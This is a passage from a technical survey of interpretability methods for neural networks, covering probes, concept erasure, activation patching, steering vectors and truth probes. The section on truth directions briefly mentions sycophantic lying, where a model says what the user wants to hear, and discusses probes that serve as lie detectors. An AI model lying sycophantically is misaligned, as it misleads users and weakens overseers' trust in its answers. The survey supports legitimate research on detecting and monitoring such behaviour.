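| RLACE | Erases it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The erasure methods came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE.

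INLP and RLACE may have left little information behind, despite their low completeness. The probes used to score them were trained on ordinary activations, in which every subject is singular or plural, so their confident answers on erased activations may be meaningless. Canby and colleagues consider this a likely explanation and trace the problem to erasure itself. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so nobody can say what the correct activation would be for a subject without one. If researchers instead change "boy" from singular to plural, they can run the network on the same sentence with "boys" to see the correct activation.

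## Putting information in: swapping and steering activations

Erasing a property can show that an output depends on it, but we can't predict from this what the new output should be. A stronger test changes the property's value and checks whether the output changes to match. If BERT's activation for a hidden verb encodes a singular subject, making it encode a plural one should change BERT's prediction from "is" to "are", not just make BERT less certain. General damage to an activation can easily lower accuracy, but it will rarely produce the answer the new value requires.

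Researchers can put information into an activation by moving it along a probe's directions, copying part of it from another input's activation, or adding a vector chosen to steer the model. If the output changes to match, this is strong evidence that the network uses that information, as long as nobody selected the intervention for its effect on the output. An intervention trained to produce a desired output may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

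### Crossing a probe's boundary

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced AlterRep, which pushes an activation to the other side of a probe's boundary. They tested it on sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The correct verb is "is", because its subject is "skater". A model that wrongly placed the verb inside the relative clause "the officers love" would choose "are" to agree with "officers".

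In the experiments, AlterRep first used INLP, the erasure method described earlier, to find eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then changed only the activation's components along those directions. If c is one of these components, with positive values meaning "inside", AlterRep replaces it with α|c| to encode "inside" or −α|c| to encode "outside". The experiments used α = 4, so a component of −0.5 becomes 2 or −2.

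The probes' training sentences contained only past-tense verbs, so that the directions would not pick up visible singular and plural markings. The same words appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. Every layer of the BERT models encoded whether a word was inside a relative clause, but only changes in the middle layers affected the verb as English grammar predicts. In the standard-sized BERT, directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds.

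AlterRep moves activations along readout directions, so it can also disturb other properties, as Canby and colleagues found. General disturbance is unlikely to explain why a verb switches to agree with the noun inside the clause. It is harder to rule out that AlterRep changed a correlated property that would have the same effect, such as which noun BERT treats as the verb's subject.

### Othello-GPT

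The best-known success of this kind comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model received only sequences of moves, such as E3, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move.

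After Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They trained another version without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the model had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent or more on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, but more than 25 per cent on the untrained network. The nonlinear probes were therefore not computing the board themselves from any record of the moves.

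To test whether the model used the board, the researchers picked one square and chose a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They adjusted the activation h in small steps,

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's error when the altered board counts as correct, and α is the size of a step. They repeated this at several successive layers, because the layer after a single change tended to restore the original disc. Finally, they took as many of the model's most probable moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the wrong and missing moves.

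On 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play, the model's unaltered predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged by the altered board. The intervention reduced this to 0.12. On 1,000 positions that can't arise in legal play, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so it worked even for boards that could not have appeared in training.

These results are strong evidence that the model uses the board. The researchers chose the starting layer based on its results, but they adjusted the activations only to change the probe's reading, not to make particular moves more likely. The model's moves still changed to ones that were legal on the new board.

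### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the best layer, whereas linear probes trained with the labels "black" and "white" never exceeded about 75 per cent.

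The players alternate, so a disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's. To work out a disc's colour, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this, for the same reason it can't detect whether exactly one of two units is on. A nonlinear probe can, so it could recover the colours even if the network tracked only ownership and turns.

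Nanda and colleagues changed the board by adding a multiple of a linear probe's direction at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves, judged against the altered board.

| Change to the board | No intervention | Gradient steps with a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Disc removed | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

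These readout directions also worked well for interventions, which is not guaranteed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe using the new labels succeeds even on a single-layer Othello model.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that later research usually describes the model as first updating its board and then using it to find legal moves. This account is incomplete, because late in a game the model often computes its moves before the board. Yet when Nanda and colleagues altered the model's board in 1,000 late positions, its predictions changed to match, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model apparently still uses the board at that stage, even if it also has a quicker way to find moves. The order in which probes can decode two things is therefore weak evidence about whether one depends on the other.

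### Swapping part of an activation

For most properties, nobody can write down the correct new activation, but researchers can take one from another input. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the source input) and stores an activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" (the base input) and replaces the corresponding activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation carries information that the model uses to choose the city.

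Replacing a whole activation changes everything in which the two inputs differ there. To target one property, researchers can swap only the component along a direction v of length 1:

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning which directions to swap. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows. In one of their tasks, a network receives two pairs of items and should answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm first checks whether the items in the first pair are equal, then checks whether the same is true of the second pair.

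Suppose the base is A, A, B, C. The left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the answer is "no". The source is D, E, F, F, and its answer is also "no". If the network has a separate variable for the left pair, copying that variable's value from the source to the base should make the network treat both pairs in the base as unequal and answer "yes". Merely repeating the source's answer would give "no", which fails the test.

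DAS rotates the activation's axes, assigns some of the new coordinates to the variable and swaps their values between many pairs of inputs. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps on held-out pairs that give the predicted answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that this measure assumes different variables occupy separate parts of the activations, which may not be true of real networks.

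Unlike the interventions on Othello-GPT, DAS trains on the network's output. It can therefore find variables that no single neuron encodes, but it can also select a direction simply because swapping along it produces the right answer.

### A route that the network does not take

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how that can go wrong. In the simplest version of the argument, activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on z, but has no effect on the output. The second is the network's output, which is 0 for every input. The only activations that occur are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

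A researcher now swaps the component along v = (1, 1)/√2, with (1, 0) as the source and (−1, 0) as the base. The components of the two activations along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the new activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The output rises from 0 to 1. Exchanging source and base gives (0, −1) and an output of −1, so the output now follows z perfectly. But swapping only the first coordinate, only the second, or the whole activation leaves the output at 0. Swapping along v changes the output because the first coordinate differs between the inputs, and v carries part of that difference into the second coordinate, which normally never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". They call the apparent success an "interpretability illusion".

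They argued that the same thing happens in GPT-2 Small when it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that certain attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. The perceptron in layer 8 lies between the two groups but had seemed to contribute little. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation do not affect anything later.

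Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the perceptron's hidden units and another in the residual stream. They swapped activations between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, trying to make the model give the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which the correct name's lead over the wrong one shrank. If the lead shrank by more than 100 per cent, the wrong name is usually ahead.

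| What they swapped | Reduction in the correct name's lead (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, all hidden units | −8 | 0.0 |
| Perceptron, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Perceptron, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream, all of it | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Swapping all the hidden units slightly increased the correct name's lead, but swapping a single direction removed almost half of it. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the next weights ignore. In the two-coordinate example, removing that part leaves the direction (0, 1), along which source and base don't differ, so swapping has no effect. In the residual stream, the same removal reduced the effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. Makelov and colleagues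 regard that direction as a genuine part of the model's computation.

A similar mechanism may affect attempts to edit facts. Earlier research showed that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact the model states, even when the fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a change is nearly equivalent to swapping activations along a single direction, so it could work by activating a dormant route.

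### Are such effects illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They called these effects "simply discoveries about distributed representations" and argued that the proposed check can reject directions that everyone accepts.

Wu and colleagues' counterexample was Makelov and colleagues' own small network, which turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one. Swapping along either gives the source's output. The faithful direction, (0, 0, 1), contains a part that the output weights ignore, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculated that swapping along this remainder keeps only 20 per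 cent of the effect, so the check would also classify the faithful direction as an illusion.

However, the swapping formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, it keeps the whole effect and passes the check. The supposedly illusory direction does too, because what remains of it points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of the effect, more than the faithful one. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, although it works in the two-coordinate example.

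Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in their small network, since rotating the hidden layer's axes exchanges the directions' roles. The two-coordinate example can also be described using a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂, which makes the output (a − b)/2. Both a and b encode z, and the output depends on each, but their effects always cancel. Swapping along (1, 1) changes a but not b, so their effects no longer cancel.

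Makelov and colleagues doubt that this describes real models. They expect such directions in nearly every perceptron between two communicating components, and they find it implausible that all of these perceptrons contain two working signals that cancel. In a real transformer, a rotation that exchanged the roles would also have to mix activations from different components. Wu and colleagues reply that activations naturally vary in directions that the next weights ignore, because of the network's geometry and not because of an error in the method.

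Which description we choose matters less for deciding whether the network uses z. Under both, replacing the whole activation leaves the output unchanged, so in ordinary use the output doesn't depend on z there. The descriptions differ on whether the network reads z twice to no effect or doesn't read it at all.

Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. In their own experiment, DAS was 70 per cent accurate in the residual stream but only 4 per cent accurate in the perceptron, which they considered a failure to find anything. They pointed out that measuring the percentage reduction in the correct name's lead can exaggerate a tiny change. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead shrinks by half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components may share a signal, so three components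 that each removed half of the lead could together change the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction may only make the model repeat the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. Geiger later became a co-author of the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper presented at a 2024 conference.

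### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general explanation. They prove that for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, swapping along (1, 1) changes the output by +1 and swapping along (1, −1) changes it by −1, so swapping everything leaves it unchanged.

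Swapping part of an activation often has more effect than swapping all of it. On CausalGym, a benchmark for intervention methods, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. Swapping even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had more effect than swapping the whole residual stream (140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent).

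Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to how researchers train DAS. The usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards a direction for pushing the output further even after the effect exceeds that of replacing the entire input. When a small Qwen model judged a film review, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review. Changing only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

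Inside the network, DAS also produced effects in places where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. Researchers should therefore always report the effect of swapping the whole activation for comparison. This swap requires no training, so its effect can't come from a search for a large one. But it can miss information that the network reads and then cancels out, and it doesn't separate one property from the others that differ between the two inputs.

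### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS usually permits only linear changes of coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

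The result is less surprising given how much the map can do by itself. Since each input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables and place them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer. A perfect score may therefore provide no evidence about how the network solves the task. Pimentel and colleagues found the same problem with unrestricted probes, and it occurs here even though the method intervenes on the network.

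Sutter and colleagues tested this in practice. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of items, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Nonlinear maps were almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Their most powerful map was over 80 per cent accurate even on a network with random weights.

They also tested Pythia language models on choosing between two names. With nonlinear maps, an algorithm for the task matched models with random weights perfectly. For a 410-million-parameter model, the match was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance more closely, which is one reason to trust linear maps more. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so linear maps may learn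 part of the task too.

The theorem shows only that a matching map exists, not that a researcher could learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. Testing on new names is therefore a useful control, much as testing a probe on new words is. However, this control doesn't determine how powerful a map should be, and Sutter and colleagues note that research on probes never settled the similar question of how large a probe should be. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the property is encoded linearly.

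*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weaker support for using linear maps than it seems, because most of the research had looked only for linear representations.

### Steering and the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic described two parts of it: the activation for a combination of concepts is the sum of their vectors, and the length of a vector represents how strongly its concept is present. The weak version of the hypothesis applies to some concepts and the strong version to all of them.

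Hewitt (2026) showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that if adding a vector makes a model's answers more negative, we cannot safely infer that the vector stands for negative sentiment. Successful steering is therefore unreliable evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Using common language models, Hewitt trained a single vector v that steers for four different tasks, one of them negative sentiment, depending on its strength. Adding α₁v steers for the first task alone, α₂v for the second, and so on. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

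A later layer can easily respond in this way. Let x be the activation's component along v, and let s again replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose that two behaviours depend on

A = s(x − 1) − 2s(x − 2) + s(x − 3) and
B = s(x − 5) − 2s(x − 6) + s(x − 7).

Adding 2v to an activation with x = 0 gives A = 1 and B = 0, and adding 6v gives A = 0 and B = 1. The direction's effect depends on how far the activation moves along it, so the direction by itself doesn't represent either behaviour.

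One objection is that training can find vectors that the model never uses. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are also unnatural, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. Still, because Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, the experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that directions found in other ways behave the same way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But these vectors are enough to show that successful steering at one strength doesn't reveal what a direction represents. Testing several strengths and combinations would be more informative.

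In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features that a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a vector encoded a concept, the feature for that concept should have been prominent among the vector's components. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching feature was among the top 20 components at most 0.4 per cent of the time. The test assumes that the autoencoder has a correctly labelled feature for each concept, so missing or mislabelled features may explain some of the failures.

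Gao (2026) points out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that steering can also work on one input and fail on the next. Mehrafarin and Konstas found an extreme case when they steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in at most a few short steps instead of a long chain of written reasoning. For each question, they first had the model reason in writing and tried swapping each resulting activation into a run that had to answer immediately. They then built a direction from the activations that led to the right answer and those that didn't.

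Turning the model's activation towards a question's own direction raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent. Turning it towards the average of the directions for a task left accuracy at 46 per cent, even on the questions used to compute the average. The individual directions affected the answers, but averaging them didn't reveal a common direction for solving the task. Each direction may have worked partly because it carried information from the reasoning about its own question.

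## Whether a model knows what a probe can read from it

When a probe can use a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, people often say that the model knows which are true. They may mean that this information can be decoded from the activations, that it guides the model's answers, or that the model can report it when asked. An ordinary probe is evidence only that the information can be decoded. Researchers have to change the information inside the model to show that it guides the answers. Showing that the model can report it requires asking the model and checking that its reply depends on the probed activation.

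A model can know something in one of these senses and not in another. A model that answers "yes" to a question about a picture also encodes details of the picture that don't affect the answer. A model can also break lines of text at the right width, which requires counting characters, even when researchers find no sign of the count in the part of its activations that it uses to produce its reports.

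### Looking for truth without labels

A truth probe trained on people's labels may learn what those people believe instead of what the model does. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this with a method that uses no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS):

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), and store the model's activation for each version.
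2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting the last word.
3. Train a linear probe p, which gives each version a probability of being correct, to minimise the average of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

Exactly one of the two versions is correct, so their probabilities should add up to one. The first term penalises probabilities that don't. The second term penalises a probe that satisfies the first by always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

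Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about 4 per cent more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly, which suggests that a model's activations can encode the right answer even when its output is wrong.

However, nothing in the loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any feature with two values can reduce the loss to 0. Let b be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p(x⁺) = b and p(x⁻) = 1 − b. The first term is then (b − b)² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

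The proof allows the probe to be any function, whereas CCS uses a linear one. A linear probe can follow b only if b moves the "Yes" and "No" activations in opposite ways along some direction. A direction that simply encodes b is not enough, because b would move both activations the same way. Experiments showed that trained models contain suitable directions. When Farquhar and colleagues added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, CCS tended to detect which word had been added instead of whether the review was favourable. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS tended to detect her opinion.

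### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a simpler failure in both CCS and probes trained on labels. Probes that had learned truth from statements without "not" did badly on the same kind of statement with "not" added. A probe that accepts "Paris is in France" should reject "Paris is not in France", but these probes did not reliably do so.

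Marks and Tegmark (2023) got better results in *The Geometry of Truth* by training on statements and their opposites. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published results with those of a classifier that uses only the statements' wording. In one comparison, both methods were trained on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", and tested on translations of Spanish words. The wording classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, while linear probes on two Llama models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, were both right 97 per cent. The training and test statements share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the probes detected something more general than wording.

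Training only on "larger than" and testing on "smaller than" gave very different results. The wording classifier was wrong every time, because swapping one word reverses the truth of each comparison. The probe on the smaller model was right only 7 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned which number was larger. The probe on the larger model was right 55 per cent of the time, close to chance.

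Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained such reversals in *Truth is Universal* by describing each activation as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G encodes truth in general, and t_P encodes the product τp, which is 1 when the statement would be true without any "not". For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but its τp is 1 because "Paris is in France" is true.

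In plain statements τ and τp are equal, so a probe trained only on plain statements can't separate them and may learn the direction t_G + t_P. Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular, with lengths g and q, and score each statement by its dot product with the probe's direction. True plain statements then score 2(g² + q²) higher than false ones, but for negated statements the difference is 2(g² − q²). If q is larger than g, false negated statements score higher than true ones.

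*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern. Probes trained on plain statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements. One explanation is that early layers encode whether the city and the country match, and only later layers take "not" into account. A researcher who tested only on plain statements would have found all these layers equally good.

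### Truth probes in 2026

Bürger and colleagues' method worked well on simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) applied it to 15 models and tested it on 200 new statements in each. A random true statement scored higher than a random false one between 94 and 100 per cent of the time. The probes did much worse at a strict threshold, catching only half of the positive cases in the median model when the false-positive rate was held at 1 per cent.

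*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have many truth directions, some general and some that work only in one domain. Linear probes trained on one domain worked well on most others but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, where a model says what the user wants to hear. Training on all the domains together restored good performance, so a general direction exists even though a probe trained on one domain may miss it. The angle between two domains' probe directions, adjusted for how activations vary, almost perfectly predicted how well a probe trained on one would work on the other (R² = 0.98).

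Interventions show that such directions can affect answers. Marks and Tegmark asked Llama to label statements about Spanish words true or false, and added a truth direction to its activations. The direction given by the difference between the average true and false activations changed the labels much more than the direction given by the weights of a logistic regression, although both classified statements about equally well. This is another example of the difference between encoding and readout directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that domain-specific directions steered models more effectively than general ones. Removing a truth direction from Gemma, as described earlier, flipped 18.1 per cent of its answers.

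None of this shows whether the directions encode truth or what is widely believed, because the two nearly always coincide for facts about cities and Spanish words. Testing the probes on common misconceptions would distinguish truth from common belief. It would also be useful to test them on statements that the model gets wrong. If a probe matches the labels on those too, it has found something that the model's answers don't reflect.

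### Facts that do not reach the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases. They trained probes on a model's activations at the words of its answer to predict whether the answer was right. They then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This improved accuracy most on questions where the model did not favor the right answer, including some where it usually repeated the same mistake. The model could produce the right answer to these questions, since it was among the 30, but choosing with the probe found it more reliably than following the model's own tendencies.

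Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) defined hidden knowledge more precisely in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured how often a score ranked the correct answer higher. Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, so a score that ranks five of them correctly gets 0.83. They measured external knowledge with scores that anyone can observe, such as the probability that the model will give an answer or call it true, and internal knowledge with a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

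In three open models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40 per cent in relative terms (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). In some cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts. This can happen because the researchers supplied the correct answer, so the probe only had to score it, whereas the model had to generate it. But this doesn't explain the 40 per cent gap, because external knowledge was also measured by ranking supplied answers.

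### What the training labels contribute

Another explanation for these gaps is that the probe may have learned part of the task itself, because it was trained on labelled examples and the model answered without that help.

Sometimes the labels contribute very little. Suppose a model gives true statements a score of 2 and false ones a score of 0, but answers "true" only above 3, so it always answers "false" and is right half the time. A probe that moves the threshold to 1 is always right, but the model's scores had already separated the statements. A change of threshold can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because its measure depends only on the order of the scores. Its probe learned a direction from the labels, which meant setting thousands of weights.

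Testing on new kinds of question shows how much of a probe's skill is specific to its training task. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes for wrong answers often failed on other datasets, and concluded that models have no single encoding of truthfulness. This gives some support to the rival explanation, since a probe that had uncovered the model's own judgement of its answers should have worked on more datasets. It could also mean that a model has several such judgements, which would fit the later evidence that some truth directions are more general than others.

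Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, allow a comparison that relies less on labels. In these models, a visual encoder turns an image into activations that a language model reads. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' answers with what the researchers could read directly from the encoders. The tasks included judging depth and finding the point in one image that corresponds to a point in another.

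The complete models did far worse than their encoders, often close to chance. For matching points, the direct reading only compares the activations of image patches and picks the most similar pair. It uses no probe trained on labels, so the skill can't have come from one. But the researchers supplied the method of comparison, which the language model would have to carry out for itself.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the models lost performance. The visual information was still accessible throughout the model, and rewording the question did not solve the problem. Training the language model further helped more than training the other parts. They concluded that the language model makes poor use of the visual information it receives and falls back on expectations learned from text. These models know the answer in the sense that it can be decoded from their activations, but it does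 not guide their responses unless training teaches them to use it.

### Details in the scores of unspoken words

Information can reach the last layer without affecting the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models an image and asked, for example, "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." They then trained linear probes to predict other details, such as what the sphere was made of, from either the residual stream or only the logits, which are the scores the model gives to each possible next token.

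One dataset consists of artificial scenes of three to ten simple objects. All versions of a scene stayed in the same data split, so the probes could not succeed by memorising scenes. The table gives the probes' accuracy for the object in question in Qwen3-VL-8B. The last row uses twice as many scores as the model has layers, or 66 to 82 in the three models.

| Input to the probe | Colour (%) | Shape (%) | Material (%) | Size (%) |
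|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 12 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 85 | 100 | 84 | 89 |
| Scores for "Yes" and "No" | 14 | 37 | 50 | 56 |
| Highest scores, two per layer | 85 | 98 | 71 | 81 |

Probes could recover almost nothing about the object from the scores for the two answer words, but they could recover nearly as much from the scores for a few dozen other words as from the residual stream. They were best at predicting details mentioned in the question, such as the colour of a blue sphere, but could also predict details it left out. With more scores, they could estimate how many other objects were in the scene. In photographs, probes given 13 scores per layer correctly predicted whether a person was present 92 per cent of the time when the question was about something else.

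The model answers with the word that has the highest score, so small changes in much lower scores can't affect the answer. The model isn't using the information in those scores at that point, but it may have used the same details earlier, for example to find the right object.

The rival explanation is weaker here because the probes are linear and did better than guessing with as few as 100 examples. A probe may have to learn which obscure words go with metal objects, but it has no access to the image, so the differences between metal and rubber objects must come from the model. The privacy risk is the same whether or not the model uses the information. Many companies let customers see the 20 highest scores, and probes given only these scores could still predict the colour at least 45 per cent of the time if they tracked enough words.

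### A lens for words the model might say

The experiments so far compare what probes can read with what models answer. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied the third sense of knowing, the ability to report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

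An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer, as if no layers came between. This works badly in early layers, where the model encodes things differently. The new method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects for the layers in between:

1. Take the activation h_ℓ of some token at layer ℓ, and compute how a small change to it would change the final activation of that token and every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
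2. Average these matrices over many positions in about 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix J_ℓ for each layer.
3. Multiply an activation by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here, norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. The output is a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because a concept's effect on the output can depend on the context. An activation for France makes "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "French" more likely in a question about languages. Over many contexts, these specific effects tend to average out, leaving the general tendency to say "France".

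Each word has a lens vector, a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. This vector is a response direction averaged over contexts, while the weights of an ordinary probe are a readout direction. Computing lens vectors requires no labels and starts from what the rest of the network does with the activation. An activation usually has no more than about 25 strongly active lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be built from so few lens vectors. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation between activations.

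### Separating what the model can report

To show that these vectors affect what a model reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the activation's components along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

This is partly true by construction, because the researchers chose the vectors for their effect on words. A more informative experiment used encodings found without the lens. For each concept, the researchers averaged the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent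 of the original vector's variance.

They used a similar method to study two-step reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to infer that the animal is a spider, a word that isn't in the text. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The table shows how often swaps succeeded. In the first column, a swap counts as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, it counts if the new answer was the most likely one.

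| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item (%) | Reasoning in two steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| The concept's part inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| The rest of the concept's vector | 5 | 28 |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space components held fixed | 0 | 6 |

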